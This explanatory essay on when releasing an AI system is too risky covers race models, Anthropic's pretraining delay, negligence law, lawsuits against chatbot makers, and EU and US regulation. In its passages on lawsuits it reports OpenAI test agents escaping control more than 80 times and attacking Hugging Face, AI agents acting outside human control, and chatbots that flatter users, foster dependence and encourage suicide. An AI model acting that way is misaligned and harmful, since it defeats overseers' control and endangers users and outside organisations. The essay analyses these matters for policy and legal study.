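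The people who gain from an early release may also be different from the people it harms. Safer cars reduce the average risk for passengers, other drivers and pedestrians, and most people are in each of these groups at some point. Grok gave users the sexualised images they asked for, which harmed the women in the pictures. RAND's comparison adds up lives, so someone who prefers a fixed limit on individual risk could accept all its numbers and still reject the same reasoning for a chatbot.

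A car crash leaves a wreck and a police report, so the carmaker can find the fault and count how often it occurs. An AI firm often can't tell whether its chatbot's bad advice hurt anybody. When it can't, it learns less from early release than a carmaker would, and most of the benefit in the simplified example came from learning.

However, generative AI is easier to release in part than a self-driving car. A car that can't handle junctions is of little use, but a chatbot that refuses questions about drug doses can still help with homework. An AI firm therefore seldom faces RAND's choice between releasing everything now and releasing nothing for years. The worst outcome could also be more severe with AI than with one faulty car, because AI might contribute to a pandemic.

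The analogy works best for a product like the assistant in Nairobi, where there was a measured human baseline, the patients who bore the risks also stood to gain, and reviewers could count the errors. It works worst for products like Meta's companions for teenagers, where the benefit was vague and a known group was in danger.

### Who pays when a firm is wrong

The case against early release starts from the firm's incentives. Suppose a release brings society $100 million in benefits, of which the firm earns $20 million, and causes $150 million in harm, of which the firm pays for $15 million. The firm makes $5 million, but society as a whole has a net loss of $50 million. The $135 million of harm that the firm doesn't pay for is an externality.

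Firms don't keep all the gains either. Many people use chatbots for free, and a published discovery helps competitors. The firm in this example would earn only $20 million from a harmless product worth $100 million to society, so it would refuse to spend $25 million developing it. Private incentives can therefore stop firms from developing good products as well as lead them to release bad ones. The danger of rushing is greatest when a product earns a lot quickly and its harm appears late or falls on people who can't easily sue.

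Competition makes rushing more tempting. Suppose a new model is worth $1 a month more than the old one to each of 100 million users. A six-week delay costs users about $150 million. If ten million of them switch to a competitor for a year, at $20 a month, the firm loses $2.4 billion in sales. Being able to switch reduces users' losses from the delay and increases the firm's.

*The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over five years. The leading developers will have to profit from that investment, which means staying ahead of each other and of cheaper open-weight models. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, told Mills he doesn't believe AI can be scaled up safely.

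Optimists reply that firms can be sued or prosecuted if their products are unsafe, which gives them a reason to be careful. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls liability vital but insufficient, because firms' incentives still differ from society's. One reason is that bankruptcy limits how much a firm can lose. If a release has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, the expected harm is $100 billion, but a firm worth $1.5 trillion has an expected loss of at most $15 billion. It would therefore gain by releasing the model for an expected profit of $20 billion. Amodei also wants regulation, not just liability.

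### A model of a race

Even a developer that would suffer fully from a disaster may take too much risk if it fears that a rival will win. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman showed how in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), published by Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. In their model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI:

1. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*.
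2. Each team chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
3. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins.
4. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s*. Otherwise there is a disaster, which is worth 0 to every team.
5. A team values its own safe AI at 1 and a rival's safe AI at 1 − *e*. The number *e*, called enmity, runs from 0 to 1.
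6. Each team chooses the *s* that is best for it, given what the others choose.

A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins as long as the AI is safe, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers losing to a safe rival as bad as a disaster. The maximum skill level, *μ*, measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. When *μ* is 1, the most skilled team taking full precautions would only tie with the least skilled team taking none.

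In the simplest case, none of the *n* teams knows any team's capability, including its own. Suppose all of them choose the same safety level *s*, and one considers lowering its own by a tiny amount *d*. Its chance of winning rises by *d*/*μ*. Winning is worth *s* and losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, so the gain is *es* × *d*/*μ*. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and its AI would now be less safe if it did, which lowers its expected payoff by *d*/*n*. The gain and loss are equal when *s* = *μ*/(*ne*), with *s* capped at 1. Safety falls as the number of teams or the enmity rises.

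With two teams, full enmity and a *μ* of 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the chance is 80%. The table shows the model's results at full enmity when teams know more.

| What the teams know | *μ* = 1, two teams | *μ* = 1, five teams | *μ* = 2, two teams | *μ* = 2, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
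| Their own capability | 67% | 83% | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman were surprised that information increased the danger. A team that knows it is weak cuts its precautions to stay in the race. When every team's capability is public, the leader can take precautions only in proportion to its lead. With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity, its safety level can be at most 0.2, because a rival could overtake it if it were any more careful. More information doesn't always increase the danger, though. With an enmity of 0.5, a *μ* of 1 and two teams, the chance of disaster is 0% if neither knows its own or its rival's capability, 56% if each knows only its own, and 42% if both capabilities are public.

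Based on the model, firms could reduce enmity by sharing the winner's gains, and a law could set a minimum level of precautions, *s*, for everyone. Merging teams would usually help but would also concentrate power. Public rankings of AI models help customers, but they also let each firm see exactly how far ahead it is. Amodei says the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and in this model such a close race is a reason to expect few precautions.

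The model's assumptions fit a race to superintelligence better than an ordinary launch. In the model, the first team wins everything and precautions only slow a team down. But Google caught up after OpenAI released ChatGPT first, and precautions can also attract customers or prevent an embarrassing failure. Google's change of course in 2023 shows that a rival's release can weaken a firm's caution even when second place is worth a lot. The model also has every team suffer fully from a disaster. When most of the harm falls on outsiders, a firm has even less reason to be careful than the model implies.

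### Whether size makes a firm more careful

Large firms have a reputation to lose, and Google's leaders gave this as a reason for holding back its chatbot in 2022. A firm with large assets can also pay for more of the damage it causes, so the threat of a lawsuit deters it more than it deters a startup that would go bankrupt. In the race model, a large firm that was far ahead could be careful without losing its lead, but today's leaders aren't far enough ahead to rely on that.

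Precautions also cost a large firm less per user. A filter that costs $10 million to build costs $10 per user for a firm with a million users, but would cost about 1.5 cents per user if spread over the Gemini chatbot's 650 million monthly users. Under HSE's test of whether another precaution would be grossly disproportionate, large firms therefore have to do more. They should, because the same failure rate would hurt 650 times as many people at the larger firm.

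But a large firm can absorb penalties that would destroy a small one. New Mexico's $942 million judgment against Meta equals about two days of the company's 2024 revenue. A firm that can put AI in front of its existing users by default also has less need to persuade them that the product is good. If the product is bad, many will put up with it because they came for something else.

The evidence doesn't settle which effect is stronger. In the AI Safety Index, Google and Meta scored below the much younger Anthropic and OpenAI, but xAI, the youngest of the five, scored lowest. It is reasonable to demand more precautions from a firm because it is large, but not to assume for that reason that it takes them.

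A reputation for safety can also hurt a firm. Before Anthropic sold shares to the public, it warned investors that its views on AI safety might bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*). If customers reward caution while a government punishes it, concern for reputation could make a firm either more or less cautious.

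### Anthropic's six-week delay

On November 30, 2026, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident prompted the decision. Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

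Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in such a close race. Forecasters who modelled the delay thought it would make almost no difference to when dangerous AI arrives. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives a median estimate of two to three days' postponement from the AI Futures Project's model, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic delayed one training run but continued its research, so it can use the time to find better methods for that run.

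Amodei also announced that, as an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research into making future models more capable. He wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days at first. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same forecasting model to estimate how a waiting period would affect when superintelligence, or ASI, arrives.

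| Measure | Lifland's median estimates | Gould and Bostock's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Delaying one pretraining run by six weeks | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2 to 3 days later | None given |
| 14-day wait after each new model | Full automation of AI research about 2 weeks later; nearly all white-collar work about 4 weeks later | Superintelligence 37 days later |
| 60-day wait (60 to 90 days for Lifland) | The same milestones about 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months later | Superintelligence 126 days later |

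The waits have limited effect because researchers keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Both sets of estimates come from the same forecasting model, so their similarity doesn't confirm them, and Lifland stresses that the uncertainty is high. If the estimates are roughly right, even the longer wait gains only about four months. Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

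METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, ABC News reports. At that speed, even if the company stopped all work for six weeks of the year, it would make about as much progress in the other 46 as it used to make in 92.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to a car driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks Amodei's plan amounts to slowing to 85 when the driver needs to stop. That follows if one shares his view of how close the danger might be. If it is further away or easier to avoid, a modest slowdown that improves safety measures could be enough.

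The delay may still be worthwhile for its stated purpose. If the weights are harder to steal in January than in November, the delay has reduced a risk even if the model's capabilities arrive almost on schedule. Amodei and the forecasters can also both be right, because a six-week delay may lose Anthropic customers while barely slowing the technology. A critic who wants a slower pace would consider this the worst combination, since the firm would lose a lot of business for little public benefit. Investors showed no obvious concern about such a loss, however. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, although one day's trading can't show why.

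Outsiders can't yet tell how much Anthropic gave up. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether the company might simply be between training runs and using its chips for other work. Another replied that an employee would expose such a trick. Evaluators working inside the company could settle the question by reporting how it used the chips and which security measures it completed.

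### The statement calling Anthropic unsafe

The day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. It also accuses the company of using "safety branding" to attract investors and staff while weakening its pledges and lobbying for rules that suit it. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, explains that the charge about pledges refers to the commitments to pause that Anthropic dropped in February.

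*AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people had signed by November 24. They include the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker, campaigners for a pause, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Agreement among people who usually disagree is a reason to take the charge of hypocrisy seriously. It is weaker evidence about technical risk, because many signatories are novelists, philosophers or pure mathematicians. A few also have ties to Anthropic's competitors, such as xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin.

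The statement's introduction says that Anthropic's rivals are racing too, but that only Anthropic presents itself as a safety company. A reader could accept this criticism and still think Anthropic is the most careful of the leading developers, as the AI Safety Index's grades suggest, though the most careful firm in a race can still be unsafe.

Amodei's second essay, published 12 days later, defends Anthropic's strategy, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He argues that a successful firm can show that responsible practices are possible and make others copy them. For example, he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. He admits that while a leading firm has more influence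 on others, it also speeds up the whole field.

Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic's example leads other firms to copy its speed as well as its safety practices, and that those practices are still far from adequate. Amodei concedes that the strategy works to some extent for a firm in second place, which weakens the case for trying to lead.

RogerDearnaley, another commenter on the LessWrong post, makes a simple case for staying in the race. Suppose things have an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic develops the most powerful AI quickly, and a 60% chance if anyone else does. Stopping alone would then make a good outcome less likely. If Anthropic has an even chance of being first, stopping would lower the overall chance from 70% to 60%.

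That calculation assumes Anthropic's presence doesn't make the others less careful. If the extra competition lowers everyone's chance of success by more than ten percentage points, the world would be better off without Anthropic in the race. No one has measured this effect. Every firm can also think of itself as the careful one, and if four firms each join because they trust themselves more than the other three, some of them are mistaken.

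In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom. But Karpf points out that Anthropic is currently winning that race, and questions whether the industry should regulate itself. Amodei wants the government to be able to block releases and training that pose an unacceptable risk. Lifland agrees, though he expects many decisions to be disputed because the science of assessing risk is so poor. He would still rather have officials make those decisions than trust companies to weigh the risks and benefits of their own products in the public's interest.

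## How courts and regulators decide whether the risk was excessive

Courts and regulators have long judged whether carmakers and drug companies took too much risk, and people are now asking them to judge AI firms too. A court usually considers one injury after it has happened, while a regulator can set rules in advance for every release, but without anyone yet knowing which dangers are real.

### Negligence and the Hand formula

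A firm is negligent if it owes people a duty of care, fails to take reasonable care and injures someone as a result. The best-known American account of reasonable care comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbor and sank while the man in charge of it was ashore. Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (*P*), the gravity of the injury if it did (*L*), and the burden of adequate precautions (*B*). The owner is at fault for skipping a precaution if

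*B* < *P* × *L*

Most precautions reduce a danger without removing it, so one compares the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it prevents. Suppose a delay would cost $30 million and cut the chance of a $2 billion harm from 3% to 1%. Expected harm would fall from $60 million to $20 million. That $40 million reduction exceeds the cost, so the firm has a duty to delay. If a second delay cost the same and cut the chance from 1% to 0.5%, it would reduce expected harm by only $10 million, so the firm would have no duty to make it. Each delay has to be tested separately. Together they cost $60 million and reduce expected harm by $50 million, so a firm that presented them as a package could make even the first look excessive.

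A firm that takes every precaution it is required to take is not negligent, even if the disaster happens. The formula is also less demanding than HSE's test, under which a firm might have to spend well over $40 million to prevent $40 million of expected harm.

Firms and their critics can disagree about what to include in *B*. In the earlier example of a six-week delay, users lost $150 million while the firm lost $2.4 billion in sales to a competitor. If *B* means the cost to society, most of the $2.4 billion should be excluded, because the competitor earns it instead. A firm would prefer to count all of it.

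Juries seldom see such figures. The judge usually tells them to consider what a reasonably careful person would have done, and the lawyers argue about likelihood, severity and cost in words. Numbers would not always help. If the delay cut the chance of harm from 0.3% to 0.1%, it would reduce expected harm by only $4 million, and the firm would have no duty to delay. For a rare catastrophe, an expert may be unable to tell which set of percentages is more accurate.

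Hand also decided *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), in which two tugboats lost their barges in a storm they could have avoided if they had carried working radios to receive weather reports. Few tugs had them, but Hand held that common practice was not a complete defence, because an entire industry may be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. An AI firm that tests for as long as its competitors do could therefore still be negligent.

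### Defective designs and missing warnings

Injured people can also sue under strict product liability, where they must prove that a defect in the product caused the injury but not that the maker was careless. If the alleged defect is in the design, American courts use one or both of two tests.

Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary user would expect when using it in a reasonably foreseeable way. The test works better for a chair that collapses than for a new technology, because users may have no settled idea of how safe the technology should be, and a firm can lower their expectations by telling them that chatbots make mistakes. Still, no ordinary disclaimer would lead a parent to expect a chatbot to encourage a child's suicide.

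Under the risk-utility test, the court weighs a design's dangers against its benefits and considers whether a safer design was feasible at a reasonable cost. The invented health assistant would probably fail, because a version that refused questions about doses would prevent almost as many deaths and cause far fewer. Some states require the injured person to identify a safer alternative. In California, an injured person who shows that the design caused the injury can require the firm to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. This helps the injured person considerably when the firm holds nearly all the data.

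Foreseeability matters in both negligence and product liability. A firm is generally responsible for dangers that a reasonable maker would have anticipated, including predictable misuse, even if it did not know about them. Choosing not to test is therefore a poor defence. If the firm's own system card describes the failure, that is good evidence that the firm could foresee it.

A firm must also warn users about dangers it knows or should know about, unless users would recognise them on their own. A warning doesn't usually excuse a danger the firm could reasonably have removed.

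### Garcia v. Character Technologies

One of the first chatbot cases to raise these questions involved Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters. Megan Garcia sued its maker in October 2024 over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. She alleged that he had become addicted to the app and fallen in love with a chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character, and that he and the chatbot exchanged messages moments before he killed himself. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025) summarises her allegations, including that his parents had taken him to a therapist, who didn't know about the app and blamed social media. The app was rated for ages 12 and over at the time.

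Garcia also sued Google. She alleged that in 2021 Google cited its safety and fairness policies in refusing to let two of its engineers release LaMDA. The engineers left and founded Character Technologies, and in August 2024 Google agreed to a $2.7 billion licensing deal and rehired them. Garcia used the 2021 refusal as evidence that Google knew of the danger.

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims continue. At that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true and decides only whether they could support a legal claim, so the ruling doesn't show that the app caused Setzer's death. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* quotes her main conclusion, that the app was a product "so far as" the claims arose from its defects "rather than ideas or expressions" within it. A missing age check could be such a defect.

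Conway also ruled that the defendants had created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app. The failure-to-warn claim survived because Garcia said she would have kept her son off the app if she had known of its dangers. Google could be liable as the maker of a component, and its employees' worries in 2021 made it plausible that the company knew the product was defective. The defendants argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred the claims. Conway was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that a language model's output is speech.

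The legal scholar Eric Goldman criticises almost all of this in a post on his blog, *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*. He thinks strings of words are obviously speech, and that one can't discuss a chatbot's design without discussing what it tells people. He also points out that either company might have fixed the problems that worried Google's staff in 2021, but the judge could not consider that so early in the case. He adds that firms may stop letting others build on their models if supplying a model is enough to make them liable for somebody else's app. His argument that the First Amendment prevents governments from requiring age checks online is weaker now, because in June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires them on pornographic sites.

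In its *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, the free-speech group FIRE calls Conway's First Amendment analysis "cursory" and notes that courts have rejected similar claims against other media for decades. A supporter of that view said in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* that creators shouldn't have to fear liability for harmful behavior by a tiny fraction of their audience. Mary Anne Franks, a law professor, replied in the same article that the Constitution doesn't protect all speech, and that some states make it a crime to tell someone to commit suicide. The argument about a tiny fraction is also weaker for a chatbot than for a film, because a film is the same for everyone, while a chatbot writes to one person and could respond differently to a child in distress.

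The defendants agreed to settle in January 2026 and the court dismissed the lawsuit, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). As a result, neither a judge nor a jury decided whether the app caused the death or whether its benefits outweighed its dangers.

### The San Francisco suits over ChatGPT

Those questions may come up again in San Francisco Superior Court, where a judge coordinated twelve lawsuits against OpenAI in February 2026 as *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). In one of the suits, Adam Raine's parents plead defective design and failure to warn under both strict liability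 and negligence (*Raine v. OpenAI Complaint*), so they could lose on one theory and still win on the other.

OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, not a product, as National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) explains. Strict product liability generally doesn't cover services, so if OpenAI is right, the families would have to prove that the company was careless. OpenAI also relies on the First Amendment and on Section 230, a 1996 law that protects websites from liability for content that other people post. Section 230 fits chatbots badly because the chatbot itself composes the answer. Courts have already rejected this defence for chatbots, according to *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026).

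Causation may be harder for the families to prove, because a jury would have to decide what would have happened without the chatbot. In a separate case over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI denies that the harm was foreseeable. It says it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that might have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

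The families' best evidence of a safer design may come from OpenAI, which says its October 2025 update cut unsatisfactory responses about self-harm and suicide by 65%. OpenAI could reply that it didn't know how to build that version earlier. California courts generally don't accept a later improvement as proof of negligence, since that would discourage firms from improving their products, but they allow such evidence in strict liability cases. This gives the families another reason to want the court to treat ChatGPT as a product.

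The cases are still at an early stage. In August, Judge Ethan Schulman appointed lead lawyers for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Four more suits followed in October, one of them over the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) described the litigation as continuing on December 1. In April, a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a related suit over a man who killed his mother and then himself, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

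### The states' suits of October 2026

States, by contrast, mainly accuse OpenAI of misleading people about safety. Florida sued first, on June 1, and the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) also names Sam Altman as a defendant. On October 14 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits. Texas sued OpenAI and Altman the same month under its consumer protection laws, alleging that ChatGPT often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

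*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight states mainly allege that OpenAI claimed without good grounds, particularly to parents, that its products were safe. The states allege that ChatGPT has assisted with violence and suicide, encouraged delusions, and given dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice. They also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent and of designing models to flatter users and make them dependent. Iowa adds a claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

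In a deception case, the court compares what the firm told the public with what was true, so it doesn't have to decide how much risk is acceptable. If OpenAI had accurately said that 1% of its answers to people in crisis were dangerous, a claim that it lied about the rate would fail, even if 1% was far too high. If it had promised that the product was safe for teenagers, it could lose without anyone calculating the expected harm. These suits can therefore punish false reassurance, but they are an indirect way to judge whether a release was too risky.

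A frank system card helps a firm rebut a charge of deception, but it also helps an injured person prove that the firm could foresee the harm. A vague card makes both harder. A firm can protect itself against both kinds of claim only by disclosing the fault and acting on it.

### California's suit of November 2026

California sued OpenAI on November 16 (ABC News, *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards*, 2026). The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* mainly concerns the July attack on Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was testing, rather than a release. It alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew that the models were dangerous, removed their safeguards and ran them in a flawed test environment without proper oversight. The state says OpenAI admitted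 losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and accuses it of obstructing the investigation.

The state is suing under two laws. The first, California's Unfair Competition Law, prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Under this law, the state alleges, among other things, that OpenAI misled the public about its monitoring and its secure test environments. The second, the law of public nuisance, covers activities, such as polluting a river, that interfere substantially and unreasonably with the rights of a whole community. Courts decide what is unreasonable partly by weighing how serious the harm is against the social value of the activity, so this claim requires a judgement about excessive risk. If the state wins, the court can order abatement, which means OpenAI would have to remove the danger.

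The state argues that the harm was foreseeable, partly because OpenAI itself has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. Outside court, OpenAI's research chief has blamed a testing procedure that the company no longer uses. Dropping the procedure could persuade a judge that there is less left to abate, but it doesn't show that OpenAI took reasonable care in July.

The Hand formula is fairly easy to apply here, even without good estimates. If pausing one suspicious evaluation for a week cost $1 million and an escape could do $100 million of damage, the pause would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of an escape by more than one percentage point. OpenAI's staff had already linked suspicious activity to that evaluation, so it would be hard to argue that pausing it would have reduced the chance by less.

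Four days before California sued, four advocacy groups, including Public Citizen, filed their own case. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. The groups allege that AI agents from several companies have acted outside human control, and they want court orders instead of damages. They may struggle to show that they can sue, because this law requires private plaintiffs, but not the attorney general, to have lost money or property.

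By early December 2026, none of the lawsuits described here had reached a verdict. The closest comparison is with lawsuits over social media, in which states and families made similar arguments. By June, according to Stan, those suits had led to $375 million in verdicts. New Mexico's later judgment against Meta covered much more than chatbots, so it doesn't show how a jury would decide a case about a chatbot alone.

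### Strict liability and firms that can't pay

Some people want AI firms to pay for the harm they cause even when nobody can prove negligence or a defect. In *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (2026), Kahn compares this to the rule for tiger owners, who in many places must pay for any injury the animal causes, however careful they were. Supporters argue that an injured person can rarely find out what went wrong inside a model or an AI company, so requiring proof of carelessness protects careless firms.

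Strict liability would also change which products firms release. In the worked example, $20 million of expected harm remains even if the firm delays. The firm would pay for all of that harm under strict liability, but for none of it under negligence, because by delaying it has taken the precaution it owed.

| Firm's expected cost | Negligence | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| Release without the delay | $60 million | $60 million |
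| Release after the delay | $30 million | $50 million |

Under both negligence and strict liability, the firm saves money by delaying. But if the product would earn $40 million, the firm gains $10 million by releasing it under a negligence rule and loses $10 million under strict liability. If the product is also worth only $40 million to society, strict liability gives the better result, because the delay and the remaining harm together cost $50 million. If users gain another $100 million that the firm can't charge for, strict liability stops a product whose benefits to society exceed its costs.

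Kahn also warns that strict liability might not work, could curtail open-source AI, and might push AI companies into their customers' businesses. A developer of open weights would have to pay for harm from uses it can't monitor or stop. A firm that had to pay for a customer's mistakes with its model might prefer to serve that customer's clients itself. One could reduce these problems by limiting strict liability to severe harm, or to autonomous actions that no user requested. In such cases the developer usually has more control than anyone else.

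No liability rule works properly if the firm can't pay for the harm it causes. If the firm in the example had only $500 million, the delay would cost $30 million but reduce its expected payment by only $10 million, from $15 million to $5 million. The firm would therefore release immediately under either strict liability or negligence. With these figures, the threat of a lawsuit would make the firm wait only if it had at least $1.5 billion to lose.

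Character.AI shows how quickly the money can disappear. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that the company was worth more than $1 billion in March 2023. It filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, with more than $50 million in debt and an opening bid of $20 million from Disney, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. The bid is for a licence to its intellectual property. If the bid were the only money available and all creditors had equal priority, each would get at most 40 cents on the dollar before legal fees. Any new award to an injured family would reduce each creditor's share.

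The company wants to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). A buyer could then acquire the technology without taking on claims from people the app had already harmed. Those people would have to seek payment from the sale proceeds. The notice scheduled an auction for December 1 and a court hearing for December 3 and 4.

The lawsuits were probably not the only cause of the bankruptcy. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reports that the chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", while Law360's account emphasises high development costs. Still, the bankruptcy shows why Garcia's claim against Google mattered, because Google, unlike Character.AI, could have paid almost any award.

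Lawmakers could require AI firms to carry insurance or hold a minimum amount of capital, as they do for some other dangerous activities. An insurer would have reason to inspect a firm's precautions before setting its price. But insurers would struggle to price a catastrophe that has never happened, and nobody could insure against human extinction. If the potential harm is too large for any firm to pay for, whether the risk is excessive has to be decided before release.

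### What the European Union requires

The European Union has both a regulator for the most capable general-purpose models and a liability law for defective products. Its AI Act classifies these models as having "systemic risk" because their failures or misuse could cause large-scale harm, and it requires their developers to assess and reduce that risk.

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how a developer can comply. It specifically covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and harmful manipulation. A firm that signs the safety chapter promises to decide whether the risk is acceptable as follows:

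1. It defines measurable tiers for each of these risks, based on what the model can do. At least one tier must be above the level the model has reached.
2. It explains how it will use the tiers to decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable, and why that method is sound.
3. It adds a safety margin in case its tests missed a capability, the model improves later, or someone gets around a safeguard.
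4. It goes ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards or restrict, withhold or withdraw the model, and then assess the risks again.

This explains some of the language in recent safety frameworks, such as the safety margin and "acceptable" risks that replaced xAI's numerical limits. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the whole code in 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still comply with the AI Act and show its compliance in another way.

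The code sets no numerical limit on acceptable risk. The firm still chooses the risk tiers, as it does in its own framework, but it must justify them to a regulator that can disagree. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test models itself, and order a firm to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine a firm up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

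The AI Act excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it may not cover an incident like the attack on Hugging Face. Signatories to the code also promise to stop developing a model if they find its risks unacceptable. How much that promise adds for an unreleased model depends on whether the Commission can enforce it.

The new Product Liability Directive lets individuals claim for death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm without proving that the firm was careless. It covers products that go on the market after December 9, 2026, and counts software, including AI, as a product, so the dispute over whether ChatGPT is a product or a service would matter much less in Europe.

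The test resembles the American consumer-expectations test. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider foreseeable uses, the needs of the product's intended users, and the effects of any ability it has to keep learning after release. A firm may also be liable if it fails to provide a safety update for a product it still controls.

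The directive also makes it easier to prove a case against a firm that holds all the evidence. A judge can order the firm to disclose documents and, if it refuses, can presume that the product was defective. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the injured person may only have to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, was likely.

Firms can still escape liability if the defect was impossible to discover given the state of scientific and technical knowledge, although member states may remove this defence in some circumstances. The defence depends on what anyone could have discovered, not on what the firm knew, so a firm can't use it just because it tested for only three days. The directive also allows, but doesn't require, member states to set up funds for victims of bankrupt firms.

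### California's law and the bills in Congress

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. A large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report catastrophic risks. But the state can't use it to block a release, and the maximum fine of $1 million per violation is far less than 3% of a large firm's turnover.

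The United States has no comparable federal law. In October 2026 the White House ordered Anthropic and other leading AI companies to disclose any incidents involving rogue agents and to help the organisations affected. Kahn described this as the closest the Trump administration had come to imposing a requirement on them. Three proposals in Congress would go much further, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. All three would leave stronger state laws in place.

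| Law or proposal | Distinctive feature | Could officials block a release? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Firm must justify its own risk criteria | Yes | In force |
| California's SB 53 | Firm must publish and follow a framework | No | In force |
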